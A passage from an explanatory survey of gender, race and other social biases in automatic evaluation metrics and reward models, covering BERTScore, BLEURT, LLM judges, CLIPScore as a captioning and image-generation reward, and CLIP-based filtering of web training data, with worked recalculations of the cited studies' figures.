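| MoverScore | Model-based | 13.24 | 3.35 |
| BLEURT | Model-based | 20.93 | 4.21 |

The gender bias scores of the two types of metric don't overlap. Swapping "she" for "he" hardly changes a word-overlap score because neither pronoun appears in the reference, so both count as the same mismatch.

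The race results are much less clear. The average gap was 2.8 points for model-based metrics and 1.0 for word-overlap metrics, but METEOR had a larger gap than BERTScore, PRISM or BARTScore. We can't conclude that these metrics are fairer about race than about gender, because the gender candidates all stay very close to their references, which probably narrows the range of scores and makes each gap look larger after rescaling.

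### Inherited and added bias

A model-based metric can inherit bias from its language model, and more can enter when engineers turn that model into a metric. Sun and colleagues call these intrinsic and extrinsic bias. How much bias the conversion might add depends on the type of metric:

- BERTScore and MoverScore match embeddings, and the matching rule can magnify small differences between them. In one of the researchers' examples, MoverScore matched "she" to "nurse" but "he" only to "the".
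- BLEURT learns to predict human ratings, so it can also learn the raters' biases or those in its artificial training examples.
- BARTScore uses the probability that a language model would write one sentence after reading the other. It needs no further training, so the researchers attribute all its bias to the language model. PRISM works similarly, but its developers trained it on paraphrases, which could add bias.

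To separate the effect of the metric type from that of the language model, the researchers ran several of the metrics with different language models. They concluded that the type of metric mattered more. The ranges below show the lowest and highest gaps for each metric.

| Metric | Language models tried | Average gap, six attributes | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 2 | 4.9–5.2 | 3.7–9.5 |
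| BERTScore | 5 | 5.1–6.3 | 3.8–8.7 |
| MoverScore | 3 | 7.4–7.8 | 6.7–13.2 |
| BLEURT | 4 | 9.8–15.2 | 6.5–30.0 |

The averages support that conclusion more strongly than the gender gaps do. Changing the language model more than doubled BERTScore's gender gap. The best evidence for added bias is that, among metrics using the same model, BERT-base, the gender gap was 8.7 in BERTScore, 11.4 in MoverScore and 30.0 in BLEURT. Different score ranges might explain part of this increase. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings made BLEURT worse, but they did not test this by training a version without the ratings.

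BARTScore's gender gap also depended on the direction of the calculation. With its larger language model, the gap was 14.2 when BARTScore measured how likely the candidate was given the reference, and 3.7 in the opposite direction. This makes sense, because predicting the candidate requires the model to estimate how likely "she" or "he" is. The usual method averages both directions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.763 with human ratings of translations. Using only the fairer direction lowered the correlation to 0.744.

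### What an average gap leaves out

An average of absolute gaps can't distinguish a consistent stereotype from random wobble. An average of signed gaps, which keeps the plus and minus signs, can miss a real bias because opposite gaps cancel. Take four invented gaps:

| Job in the sentence | Stereotyped pronoun | "She" score minus "he" score | Stereotyped score minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | she | +8 | +8 |
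| Nurse | she | +6 | +6 |
| Carpenter | he | −8 | +8 |
| Chief | he | −6 | +6 |
| *Signed average* | | *0* | *+7* |
| *Absolute average* | | *7* | *7* |

This metric favours the stereotype every time, but the signed average of "she" minus "he" is zero. Suppose another metric's gaps in the last column are +8, −6, −8 and +6, with no pattern behind the signs. Its signed average is also 0, and its absolute average is still 7. When the signs are random, more sentences would bring the signed average closer to zero but would not reduce the absolute average.

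Sun and colleagues defend absolute gaps by arguing that a metric favouring the stereotype half the time and its opposite the other half still treats each pair unfairly. They consider the signed average a useful complement and report it for gender, counting gaps towards the stereotype as positive. BLEURT's absolute gap is larger here because they used a language model other than the default.

| Metric | Absolute | Signed |
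|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 6.99 | 4.43 |
| PRISM | 7.13 | 1.31 |
| BARTScore | 9.47 | 3.54 |
| MoverScore | 13.24 | 1.67 |
| BLEURT | 27.08 | 7.92 |

BERTScore has the smallest absolute gap of the five and the second-largest signed gap. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, random variation would typically move the average of 396 pairs by about 0.4 points for BERTScore and 0.8 for MoverScore. BERTScore's signed gap is about ten times its typical random variation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. MoverScore's is only about twice its own, which is weak evidence of a consistent stereotype, especially as sentences about similar jobs may not be independent.

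A metric can have a small signed average and still consistently favour one gender. If it always scored "he" higher, it would favour the stereotype for carpenters and go against it for clerks, and these gaps would cancel out. Gao and Wan (2022), in *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, found a consistent preference for male wording in BLEURT. They took captions that mentioned only men, made female versions, and scored both against references with no gendered words. BLEU scored the two versions equally in every pair, but BLEURT scored the male version higher in 90% to 97% of pairs, depending on the dataset and on how they combined several references.

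In one dataset, BERTScore's averages for the male and female captions were equal to three decimal places (0.898), but the male version scored higher 59% of the time. The original captions were all male, so any awkwardness from swapping the gender words would lower the female versions' scores. But awkward wording alone would not easily explain why BLEURT's preference was so much stronger than BERTScore's.

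Which average is better depends on how engineers will use the score. Absolute gaps matter when a single score decides something, such as whether a sentence passes a filter. Signed gaps are more informative when a model trains on many labels, because random errors largely average out, as the squared-error calculation showed, while consistent ones remain. Engineers should calculate the signed average by gender as well as by stereotype.

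### Adapters and debiased models

Sun and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the gender gap. They replaced BERT in two of the metrics with the debiased versions that Webster and colleagues made, including the one trained on text with gender words swapped. They also built adapters, which are small sets of new parameters inserted into each layer of a language model while its original parameters stay fixed.

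Two losses train the adapter. For a neutral reference r and two candidates c₁ and c₂ that differ only in gender, the first is

[M(c₁, r) − M(c₂, r)]²,

where M is the metric's score. This loss is zero when the scores are equal. The second penalizes changes to the metric's original scores on ordinary sentence pairs, which stops the adapter from achieving equality by giving everything the same score. It may also preserve some bias, since the original scores could contain gender gaps. The researchers used about 400,000 examples for each loss.

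The table gives absolute gender gaps and correlations with human judgments, before and after each correction.

| Metric and language model | Correction | Gender gap | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, BERT-large | Gender-swapped text | 4.39 → 2.09 | 0.796 → 0.794 | 0.464 → 0.470 |
| BERTScore, BERT-large | Adapter | 4.39 → 2.69 | 0.796 → 0.792 | 0.464 → 0.468 |
| BERTScore, BERT-base | Adapter | 8.73 → 4.21 | 0.796 → 0.794 | 0.465 → 0.473 |
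| MoverScore, BERT-large | Gender-swapped text | 6.68 → 1.86 | 0.789 → 0.777 | 0.412 → 0.440 |
| BLEURT, BERT-base | Adapter | 29.97 → 10.46 | 0.766 → 0.807 | – |
| BARTScore, BART-base | Adapter | 3.67 → 2.35 | 0.775 → 0.767 | 0.325 → 0.307 |

The corrections removed roughly 35% to 70% of the gap and usually reduced accuracy very little. BARTScore lost the most accuracy on summaries, about 5%, while BLEURT became more accurate. Training adapters also takes fewer resources than training a new language model, and engineers can remove them when they aren't needed.

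Results on these accuracy tests would hardly change if a corrected metric had become insensitive to gender. A separate test should check that the wrong pronoun still lowers the score when the reference specifies gender. The researchers corrected only gender bias, so the adapters' effect on racial bias is unknown.

Sun and colleagues warn that biased metrics could reward biased text generators, whose output might then enter new training data. They did not train a generator on the scores or use the scores to choose one, so their results show gaps in the scores but not an effect on a student model. Other researchers have used a biased score, CLIPScore, as a reward to train image captioning models.

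### Newer translation metrics

Many newer translation metrics need no reference translation and compare the translation with the source text. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 of them, including four language models prompted to act as judges. The tests paired English sentences that don't specify a person's gender with professional translations into languages that have to mark it. Most metrics gave masculine versions higher scores.

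A small scoring bias can greatly affect which translations pass a cut-off. With a threshold of 0.8, the metric CometKiwi 23 XXL kept 75% of the masculine Italian translations and 63% of the feminine ones, although the pairs differed only in gendered words. A translation model trained on the filtered data would be exposed to fewer feminine forms, though the researchers did not train one.

The researchers used metrics to choose the best of 50 translations from an existing model. On a scale where zero means an even balance and negative numbers mean more masculine wording, the model scored −45.7 without this step, −46.8 with CometKiwi 22 and −43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL, even though CometKiwi 23 XXL had shown the stronger masculine preference on matched pairs. A score gap is therefore not enough to predict how selection will change a model's output, which also depends on the translations available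 to choose from.

Equal scores can also mean that a model often fails to distinguish gender. Mistral 7B, one of the prompted judges, gave feminine translations 99.6% of the masculine score on average. But when the preceding sentence made the person's gender clear, it gave the correct and incorrect translations the same score 85% of the time. GPT-4o gave them different scores more often, but made 2.6 times as many errors for women as for men.

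In *FairQE*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, agreed with human ratings of German translations better than any other metric they tested (0.830). But when the source text didn't specify gender, its scores for feminine translations were 97.1% of its scores for masculine ones across six languages. CometKiwi 22 scored the two more equally (98.5%) but agreed less with human ratings (0.743).

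Jang and colleagues then combined the two. Their system writes versions of a translation in other genders and measures how much CometKiwi's score changes. The larger the change, the more weight the system gives to a language model instructed to check for gender bias. This raised the ratio to 99.4% and agreement with people to 0.812. When the source specified a gender, the system chose the correct one in 90% of cases on average, compared with 83% before, so it didn't achieve equality by ignoring gender.

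### Language models as general judges

Evidence about judges outside translation is mixed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias, including race and gender, and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several of them. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones barely changed GPT-4o's findings about 19 categories of persuasive language, with rank correlations of 0.991 and 0.987 between the original and neutral findings. Rank correlations don't detect a shift that affects every category equally, so this is better evidence that the pattern across categories stayed the same than that GPT-4o has no general preference.

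A judge can also reproduce some people's opinions better than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions matched White annotators' ratings more closely than those of Black or Asian annotators, with almost no difference between men and women. This finding is about the raters rather than the people described in the text, but it matters when a judge is used as a substitute for people in general.

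The clearest recent evidence of a race gap comes from a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compared scores for identical answers when only the race or gender in the prompt changed. On the model's own scale, rewards averaged 0.243 higher for white than for black prompts and 0.236 higher for male than for female prompts.

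A constant bonus for one prompt would not affect a training method that compares only answers to the same prompt, because every answer would receive it. But the reward model also scored answers higher when they were paired with the kind of prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This can affect training, because it rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to the user's race or gender.

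## CLIPScore as a reward for image captioning

An image captioning model writes a sentence that describes a picture. Engineers can train one by rewarding captions that match the picture, and CLIPScore is a popular measure of that match. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) showed that CLIPScore often treats men and women differently. They then trained a captioning model with CLIPScore as the reward and counted its gender mistakes before and after.

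### How CLIPScore rates a caption

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Both produce embeddings in the same space, so the cosine similarity between a photograph and a sentence can indicate how well they match. OpenAI trained the networks by contrastive learning on 400 million captioned images from the web.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this similarity into a metric:

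CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0),

where c is the embedding of the caption and v is the embedding of the image. The cosines they saw ran from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over a range of 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.28 becomes a score of 0.70.

Older metrics need captions written by people. CIDEr, for example, counts the words and phrases that a new caption shares with several human captions of the same image, and gives rare ones more weight. CLIPScore needs only the image, yet on a standard test its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.512, compared with 0.439 for CIDEr. When one noun in a caption was wrong, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", CLIPScore gave the correct version a higher score 87% of the time.

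Stereotypes could enter through the web captions. If most online photographs of nurses show women, CLIP may place "a woman who is a nurse" close to any picture of a uniform and a hospital ward, even when a man is wearing the uniform.

### Captions with the wrong gender

To test for this, Qiu and colleagues collected 92,049 images of people, covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Most came from web searches, and annotators removed the images that didn't fit. Each image has a caption with the right gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist", and one with the wrong gender, "a man who is a dentist". For each gender G and concept C, the researchers calculated how often the right caption scored higher:

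accuracy(G, C) = (1/N) Σ 1[S(right captionᵢ) > S(wrong captionᵢ)].

Here S is the metric's score, N is the number of images of that gender with that concept, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the right caption scored higher for 150 of 200 male nurses and 196 of 200 female nurses (invented figures), the accuracies would be 75% and 98%. The researchers called a concept biased when the difference between the two accuracies was statistically significant.

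By this definition, CLIPScore was biased on 54.86% of the concepts. The share was highest for activities, at 61.54%, and close to 51% for professions and objects. In one example, a photograph of a male nurse scored 0.670 with the caption "a man who is a nurse" and 0.712 with "a woman who is a nurse". A photograph of a female chef scored higher with "man" than with "woman".

Not all the differences follow stereotypes. CLIPScore was more accurate for men on miners and plumbers and for women on secretaries and makeup artists, but it was also more accurate for women on surgeons, soldiers and guns. It was more accurate for women on about two-thirds of the concepts the researchers list as biased. This may be because people captioning photographs online mention gender more often when the person is a woman, which would make "woman" a more informative word for CLIP than "man".

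The 54.86% figure doesn't measure how large the differences are. As in the résumé experiments, it depends on sample size, which ranged from 6 images of female porters to 2,558 of men standing. Removing 15 concepts with very uneven numbers of men and women lowered the share only to 50.86%, so the imbalance does not explain the result.

### Can CLIPScore identify the less biased model?

The experiments used the captioning model FIBER, which was trained on 10 million image-caption pairs and then on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human captions. Qiu and colleagues searched FIBER's captions for gender words and found the wrong gender in 6.3% of the captions for their own images and 1.4% of the captions for COCO images.

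They then made a corrected set of captions by swapping "man" and "woman" wherever FIBER had used the wrong word. CLIPScore should have rated the corrected captions higher. On the researchers' own images, the two sets had the same average (66.2 on a scale of 0 to 100), and the uncorrected caption scored higher in 53.7% of the comparisons. These cases are harder than average, because FIBER had already failed on them and some of the photographs may be ambiguous, but an engineer using CLIPScore to choose between the two sets would still have had no reason to pick the corrected one.

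*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that learn from examples in their prompts. Changing the examples substantially shifted the models' gender bias, while CLIPScore and other measures of caption quality stayed mostly stable.

### From score to reward

Captioning models usually learn in two stages, as *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (2024) describes. The model first learns to reproduce human captions word by word. It then writes its own captions and learns from them by reinforcement learning, with a metric's score as the reward.

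Qiu and colleagues used FIBER to generate five captions for each image at every training step, and weighted each caption by its CLIPScore. Suppose two of the captions for the male nurse are identical except that one says "man" and scores 0.670, while the other says "woman" and scores 0.712. Training then shifts probability towards "woman", although the photograph shows a man. A score gap too small to matter in an average can therefore determine which of two nearly identical captions the model learns to generate.

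A more obvious problem with training heavily on CLIPScore alone is that the captions can become ungrammatical. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained this way for 25 passes through COCO. CLIPScore rose from 0.758 to 0.860, and the captions became so specific that a search program found the right image from them more often than from human captions. But their grammar deteriorated, with one ending in "terminal window motion position area motionn", and the CIDEr score fell from 110.3 to 11.2. Qiu and colleagues trained for much less time, with one pass through their own images and three through COCO, and their captions stayed readable.

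### What happened to the gender errors

The table shows the share of captions with the wrong gender before and after reinforcement learning.

| Images | Reward | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | CLIPScore | 6.3% | 6.8% | Yes |
| COCO | CLIPScore | 1.4% | 1.6% | No |
| COCO | CIDEr | 1.4% | 1.2% | No test reported |
| COCO | CLIPScore + CIDEr | 1.4% | 1.3% | No test reported |

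The paper describes both increases under CLIPScore as significant, but its figures support this only for the researchers' images. The 95% confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap on those images (6.07–6.52% and 6.58–7.03%), but they mostly overlap on COCO (0.92–1.88% and 1.12–2.08%). The width of the COCO intervals suggests a test of roughly 2,300 images, in which case 0.2 percentage points is about five captions. The decrease with CIDEr is equally small.

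Qiu and colleagues also measured the share of concepts on which FIBER made significantly more errors for one gender than the other. Training on CLIPScore raised this share from 58.6% to 61.3%, or by about five concepts. They report no significance test for this change.

### How much the experiment shows

This experiment goes further than the research on BERTScore, which found gaps in the scores but didn't involve training a model on them. Qiu and colleagues showed that CLIPScore has a gender bias, used it as a reward to train a model, and found that the model then made more gender errors. The increase on their own images is too large to be due to chance in which images they tested.

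The effect is still small, about one extra error in every 200 captions. The confidence intervals account for the choice of images but not the randomness of training, so a second run might have given a somewhat different result. The experiment also covers only one captioning model. Longer or more intensive training on CLIPScore might increase the errors further. Cho and colleagues trained more intensively but did not count these errors.

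The cause is also less certain than the increase. The researchers did not train FIBER on a fair version of CLIPScore, which would have been the ideal comparison. They also didn't report results for CIDEr on their own images, because those have no human captions. Another explanation is that CLIPScore rewards detail. If training made FIBER write "a woman" where it used to write "a person", it would have more chances to get the gender wrong, even if the reward favoured neither gender. The rise in concepts with unequal errors is only weak evidence against this explanation.

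The researchers compared only men and women, classified by appearance, and did not test for racial bias. No later study appears to have repeated the training experiment with race. The closest evidence, from *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), concerns only the score. They added adjectives to captions without changing the images. Adding "African" lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while adding "American" or "European" raised it by about 1%, even for objects such as a bed, where the picture supports none of these words. Among captions written by people, those containing "African" scored about 5% lower than matched captions containing "American" or "European". A captioning model trained on CLIPScore would therefore lose reward for using the word "African", but Agarwal, Patel and colleagues did not train one to see whether it would stop using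 it.

### Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore

Qiu and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which is to add the two scores:

combined score = CLIPScore + CIDEr.

For the male nurse, the human-style reference is "a photo of a man who is a nurse", and the scores are:

| Caption | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a man who is a nurse" | 0.670 | 7.004 | 7.674 |
| "a woman who is a nurse" | 0.712 | 2.998 | 3.710 |

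CLIPScore rates the wrong caption 0.042 higher than the right one, while CIDEr rates the right one about 4 higher. CIDEr's margin is about 95 times as large, so it determines which caption gets the higher combined score. The combined score was not biased on any of the concepts in the dataset. It also correlated slightly better with human ratings than CLIPScore did (0.538 compared with 0.515 in the researchers' own calculation).

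The perfect result on gender follows from how the researchers built the test. Every reference contains the correct gender word, so a metric that counts shared words will always score the correct caption higher. If the reference were "a photo of a nurse", neither "man" nor "woman" would match it. CIDEr would score the two captions almost equally, so CLIPScore's higher score for "woman" would decide which caption had the higher total. A reference with the wrong gender would be worse, because CIDEr would reward the mistake.

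The remedy therefore needs human captions that state gender correctly. COCO often provides them, which is probably why the combined reward produced fewer gender errors there than CLIPScore alone (1.3% versus 1.6%), although the difference is within the margin of error. The COCO test also took each person's gender from the human captions, so it partly measured agreement with the caption writers. The remedy isn't available for the billions of web images without reliable captions, where a metric without references is most useful.

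Adding CIDEr also loses some of the detail that makes CLIPScore attractive as a reward. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, the combined reward raised CLIPScore only from 0.758 to 0.772, while using CLIPScore alone as the reward raised it to 0.860. The combined reward's captions were grammatical but much like those of a model trained only on CIDEr.

### Rewards for generated images

Image generators reverse the task by producing a picture from a given text, and the reward measures how well the two match. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify gender or race, so the reward can influence both in the picture without making it contradict the prompt.

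CLIPScore gives higher scores to stereotyped pictures. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) found that images of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher than images of female ones for the prompt "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that produced only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software changes a picture to raise such a score. They adjusted the random noise that an image generator starts from, step by step, and left the generator's parameters unchanged. The starting pictures showed people of different races and genders, and the prompts mentioned neither. With CLIP as the reward, 36.2% of the pictures of non-White people changed to show someone the researchers' classifier labelled White, while pictures of White people almost always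 stayed White. More than 26% of the pictures of women changed to show men.

Some of this drift might have happened with any reward. The researchers had to search for unusual noise to get diverse pictures from neutral prompts, and further changes could have moved the noise back towards the generator's usual output. But when they lowered the scores instead of raising them, the non-White people in the pictures mostly kept their race, which suggests that the reward influenced the direction of the drift. The classifier was also a version of CLIP, so its errors may be related to those of the reward. The experiment changed individual pictures and did not train a student model.

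Other popular rewards, such as PickScore and the HPSv2 models, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated images, so their scores combine similarity to the text with what people like to look at. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found that this can introduce a new bias. They asked 47 people to rank faces, some by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Under either instruction, and even among real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher. PickScore and HPSv2.1 also gave higher scores to more attractive faces. By contrast, with the caption "a photo of a face", CLIP itself scored male faces somewhat higher and faces with heavy makeup lower. After Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned one image generator on HPSv2.1 and another on PickScore, both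 generators produced faces that were noticeably younger and more often female.

### A controlled test with video

The strongest evidence that a biased reward can change a trained model comes from a later study, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned copies of one video generator on different rewards. The prompts described someone doing an everyday activity, such as baking, and gave the person's ethnicity but not their gender. Three vision-language models then judged whether each video showed a man or a woman.

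The researchers also built two reward models from CLIP, training both on the same 2.94 million pairs of images. Each pair had one picture of a man and one of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. One model was trained to always prefer the man's picture, and the other to always prefer the woman's. The score gap in the table is the average standardized score for men minus the average for women. The last column gives the share of men, converted from the researchers' gender measure.

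| Reward | Score gap | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows provide the comparison that the captioning experiment lacked. Reversing the gender labels while keeping the same images and generator changed the share of men from 98% to 65%, so the difference must come mainly from the labels. But these labels were far more one-sided than any ordinary similarity score, so CLIPScore would not necessarily cause a change this large. Cai and colleagues measured a gap of only −0.07 for CLIP and did not use CLIP as a reward.

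The size of a score gap also didn't reliably predict its effect. HPSv2.1 scored women only slightly higher, yet it shifted the generator's output further towards women than the reward model that the researchers had trained to favour them. The existing reward models differ in many ways besides how they score gender, and any of these differences could have influenced which people appeared in the videos.

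These shifts are much larger than the half-point rise in captioning errors, probably partly because a caption has to fit a person who is already visible, while a video of "a person" baking can show anyone. Sivakumar and colleagues found the same contrast in text, where switching a pronoun changed a model's choices far more when the sentence was ambiguous.

The study's results for ethnicity are harder to use. Its measure subtracts one-seventh from each group's share of the videos, so no value can be lower than about −0.14, but the published table includes values as low as −0.43.

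## CLIP similarity as a filter on training data

Besides serving as a reward, CLIP similarity helps determine which examples a new model trains on. Image-text models learn from billions of web images and their alt text, the descriptions that websites provide for screen readers and search engines. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 10.9% of the images with alt text had uninformative descriptions such as "blank". To remove such pairs, engineers use CLIP to score how well each image matches its text and discard the pairs with low scores. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5 billion pairs filtered this way.

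### From a score to a weight of one or zero

A filter compares each pair's cosine similarity s with a threshold t and gives the pair a weight w:

w = 1 if s ≥ t, and w = 0 if s < t.

The student model then minimizes the average loss over the pairs that remain:

loss = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on pair i. A pair with a weight of zero has no influence on the student. In contrastive training it also stops serving as a mismatch for other pairs.

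A filter gives each pair either full weight or none, whereas CLAIF's weights could vary gradually. As with the résumé cut-off, a small score gap between groups therefore affects only pairs near the threshold.

LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of about 400 million pairs, used a threshold of 0.3, and the English part of LAION-5B used 0.28. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting data, instead keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. The resulting threshold is 0.243 with one version of CLIP (ViT-L/14) and 0.281 with another (ViT-B/32), so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. Because the share is fixed, if CLIP scores images of one group a little too low, images of other groups take their places.

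The developers chose these thresholds because the resulting models did well on standard tests, such as naming the object in a photograph. They did not check how many images of each social group would remain.

### The astronaut and the housewife

Soon after the release of LAION-400M, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) showed in *Multimodal datasets* how its CLIP similarity threshold could fail. They wrote two captions for a well-known portrait of Eileen Collins, who piloted a space shuttle in 1995.

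| Caption | CLIP similarity | Weight at t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| "a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" | 0.28 | 0 |
| "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag" | 0.31 | 1 |

If both captions had appeared online with this photograph, the filter would have discarded the accurate one and kept the sexist one. The student model would then have learned to match the astronaut's portrait with the word "housewife".

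Birhane and colleagues invented these captions to show what could happen, and they don't report finding either in LAION-400M. They say their point is how easy such examples are to make. A second example used Barack Obama's official portrait. A caption repeating the false claim that he was born in Kenya scored above 0.3, while a factual caption scored below 0.3.

The two Collins captions also differ in more than the word "housewife". The second mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit, which are visible in the picture, and these details may have raised its score more than "housewife" did. A fairer comparison would change only that word and describe "a smiling astronaut in an orange jumpsuit". Birhane and colleagues also point out that accurate descriptions of several everyday pictures in OpenAI's own demonstration of CLIP scored below the 0.3 threshold. The Collins example therefore shows that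 the filter can keep a sexist caption and reject an accurate one, but not how often this happens.

### An audit of 12.8 million pairs

Hong and colleagues looked for such effects in real data. They applied DataComp's filter, with ViT-L/14 and a threshold of 0.243, to the small version of CommonPool, the web data that DataComp starts from. The filter kept 3.84 million of the 12.8 million pairs. The researchers then compared pass rates between groups.

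The researchers first compared captions by the words they contained. Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. This may be because these words often describe the subject of an article rather than anything visible in its picture, but the filter still removes a larger share of these captions. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate of 30%. The researchers left out "black" and "white" because these words mostly described clothes, so the keyword search provides little evidence about how the filter treats captions about Black and White people.

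Pass rates for combinations of words showed some signs of stereotyping. Captions with Asian or Latin American identity words passed more often when they also mentioned women, while captions with "European" passed more often when they mentioned men. Among common words, captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned women. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men, but so did captions with "Texas" or "comfortable", which fit no obvious stereotype. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers selected the words with the largest differences from a long list, and some words appeared in as few as 100 captions. If 100 captions are split evenly between women and men, and about half of each group pass, chance alone typically produces a difference of 10 percentage points.

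### How a gap of 3.8 points becomes a gap of 22

To study the images, Hong and colleagues ran a random sample of 100,000 through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis program. About 11,000 images contained exactly one face. Rekognition labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female. After filtering, the male surplus was 63.9%, although the pass rates for male and female faces differed by only 3.8 percentage points.

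The surplus grows this much because it depends on the ratio of the pass rates. If M and F are the numbers of male and female images before filtering, and p_M and p_F are their pass rates, then

ratio after = (M / F) · (p_M / p_F).

Here 1.639 = 1.421 · (p_M / p_F), so the ratio of the pass rates is about 1.153. Since the two rates also differ by 0.038, they must be about 28.6% for men and 24.8% for women. For every 100 images of women in the original data, the numbers are:

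| | Men | Women | Male surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 142.1 | 100 | 42.1% |
| Pass rate | 28.6% | 24.8% | – |
| After filtering | 40.6 | 24.8 | 63.9% |

The same 3.8-point gap would matter less in a lenient filter. With pass rates of 88.6% and 84.8%, the surplus would rise only to about 48%. The actual filter's effect also looks smaller when measured by women's share of the single-face images, which falls from 41.3% to 37.9%. With samples of this size, the gap is more than four times what chance would typically produce.

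A slight difference in scores is enough to create this gap. If the scores for men and women both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure), a difference of 0.006 between their averages produces these two pass rates. An engineer who looked only at average scores would probably ignore a difference that small.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern *exclusion amplification*, meaning that a group with fewer examples in the original data also passes the filter less often. They checked it with a second method, comparing CLIP's embeddings of the images with its embeddings of portraits of people who had stated their own gender and race. By this method, 847 of 3,070 images of men (28%) and 608 of 2,444 images of women (25%) passed the filter. Images of men outnumbered images of women by about 26% before filtering and about 39% after.

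### Results by age and race

The gender gap reverses for young people. Among faces that Rekognition judged to be under about 20, girls and women outnumbered boys and men, and their images passed the filter more often. From 20 upwards, men were more numerous and passed more often. The filtered data therefore leans towards young women and older men. This fits exclusion amplification, because the larger group's images passed more often in both age ranges, but it doesn't fit a simple preference for men.

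The results for race do not fit the pattern. When the researchers grouped faces by comparing CLIP embeddings, the filter removed images classed as Asian most often, followed by White, Latino and Black. The White group was the largest, with 66.8% of these images before filtering, but had the second-lowest pass rate. Within the Black group, 35% of images of men passed, compared with 29% of images of women.

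These race figures need particular caution because a version of CLIP both classified the images by race and scored them for the filter. The race labels depend on which portraits CLIP scores as similar to a web image, and errors in them may be related to the filter's score. For example, if CLIP identified Black people mainly in clear, typical photographs, the "Black" group would contain unusually clear images, which might also pass the filter more often.

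### Language, region and source

The differences by language are much larger. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. Since the overall pass rate is 30%, about 20% of the captions in other languages must have passed, which puts the English share among captions that passed at about 57%. This is not surprising, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Among the other languages, Spanish, Dutch and French had some of the highest pass rates, perhaps because they resemble English.

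Pairs from websites with Western country domains or servers in Western countries also passed more often. American and British news sites had much higher pass rates than news sites elsewhere. Among pairs with English text, the regional differences were smaller and sometimes disappeared, so language explains only part of the Western advantage.

Language could also explain some of the differences between groups of people. If the share of captions in English were 14 percentage points higher for images of men than for images of women, that would produce the 3.8-point gap in pass rates without any bias in how CLIP scores faces. The low pass rate for Asian faces might come from captions in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

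The pass rate also varied by type of website. Stock photo sites had the highest rate, 20 points above the next category. These companies need precise descriptions so that customers can find their pictures. If they photograph many young women and few old ones, their captions could explain part of the age pattern. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt text, and that they can't separate this from bias in CLIP.

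The pass rates compare different images with different captions, not counterfactual pairs. Software also guessed each person's group. Rekognition offers only two genders, and face-analysis programs have higher error rates for some groups than for others. Fewer images labelled female still remain in the data, but the right correction depends on the cause. Engineers could rewrite poor captions, but if the CLIP model is biased, they need a different filter.

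### Models trained on filtered and unfiltered data

Hong and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered pairs. A lower pass rate for a group might harm a student model by giving it fewer examples of that group, or help it if the discarded captions were wrong.

A later experiment at Google DeepMind tested the effect on students directly. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, made three datasets of 5 billion pairs from the same web collection. One was a random sample of English pairs. CLIP (ViT-L/14) selected the second, also in English, and a classifier that the researchers had trained on web data selected the third. They then trained a model of the same design on each. These are the results after each model had seen 30 billion examples, with repeats:

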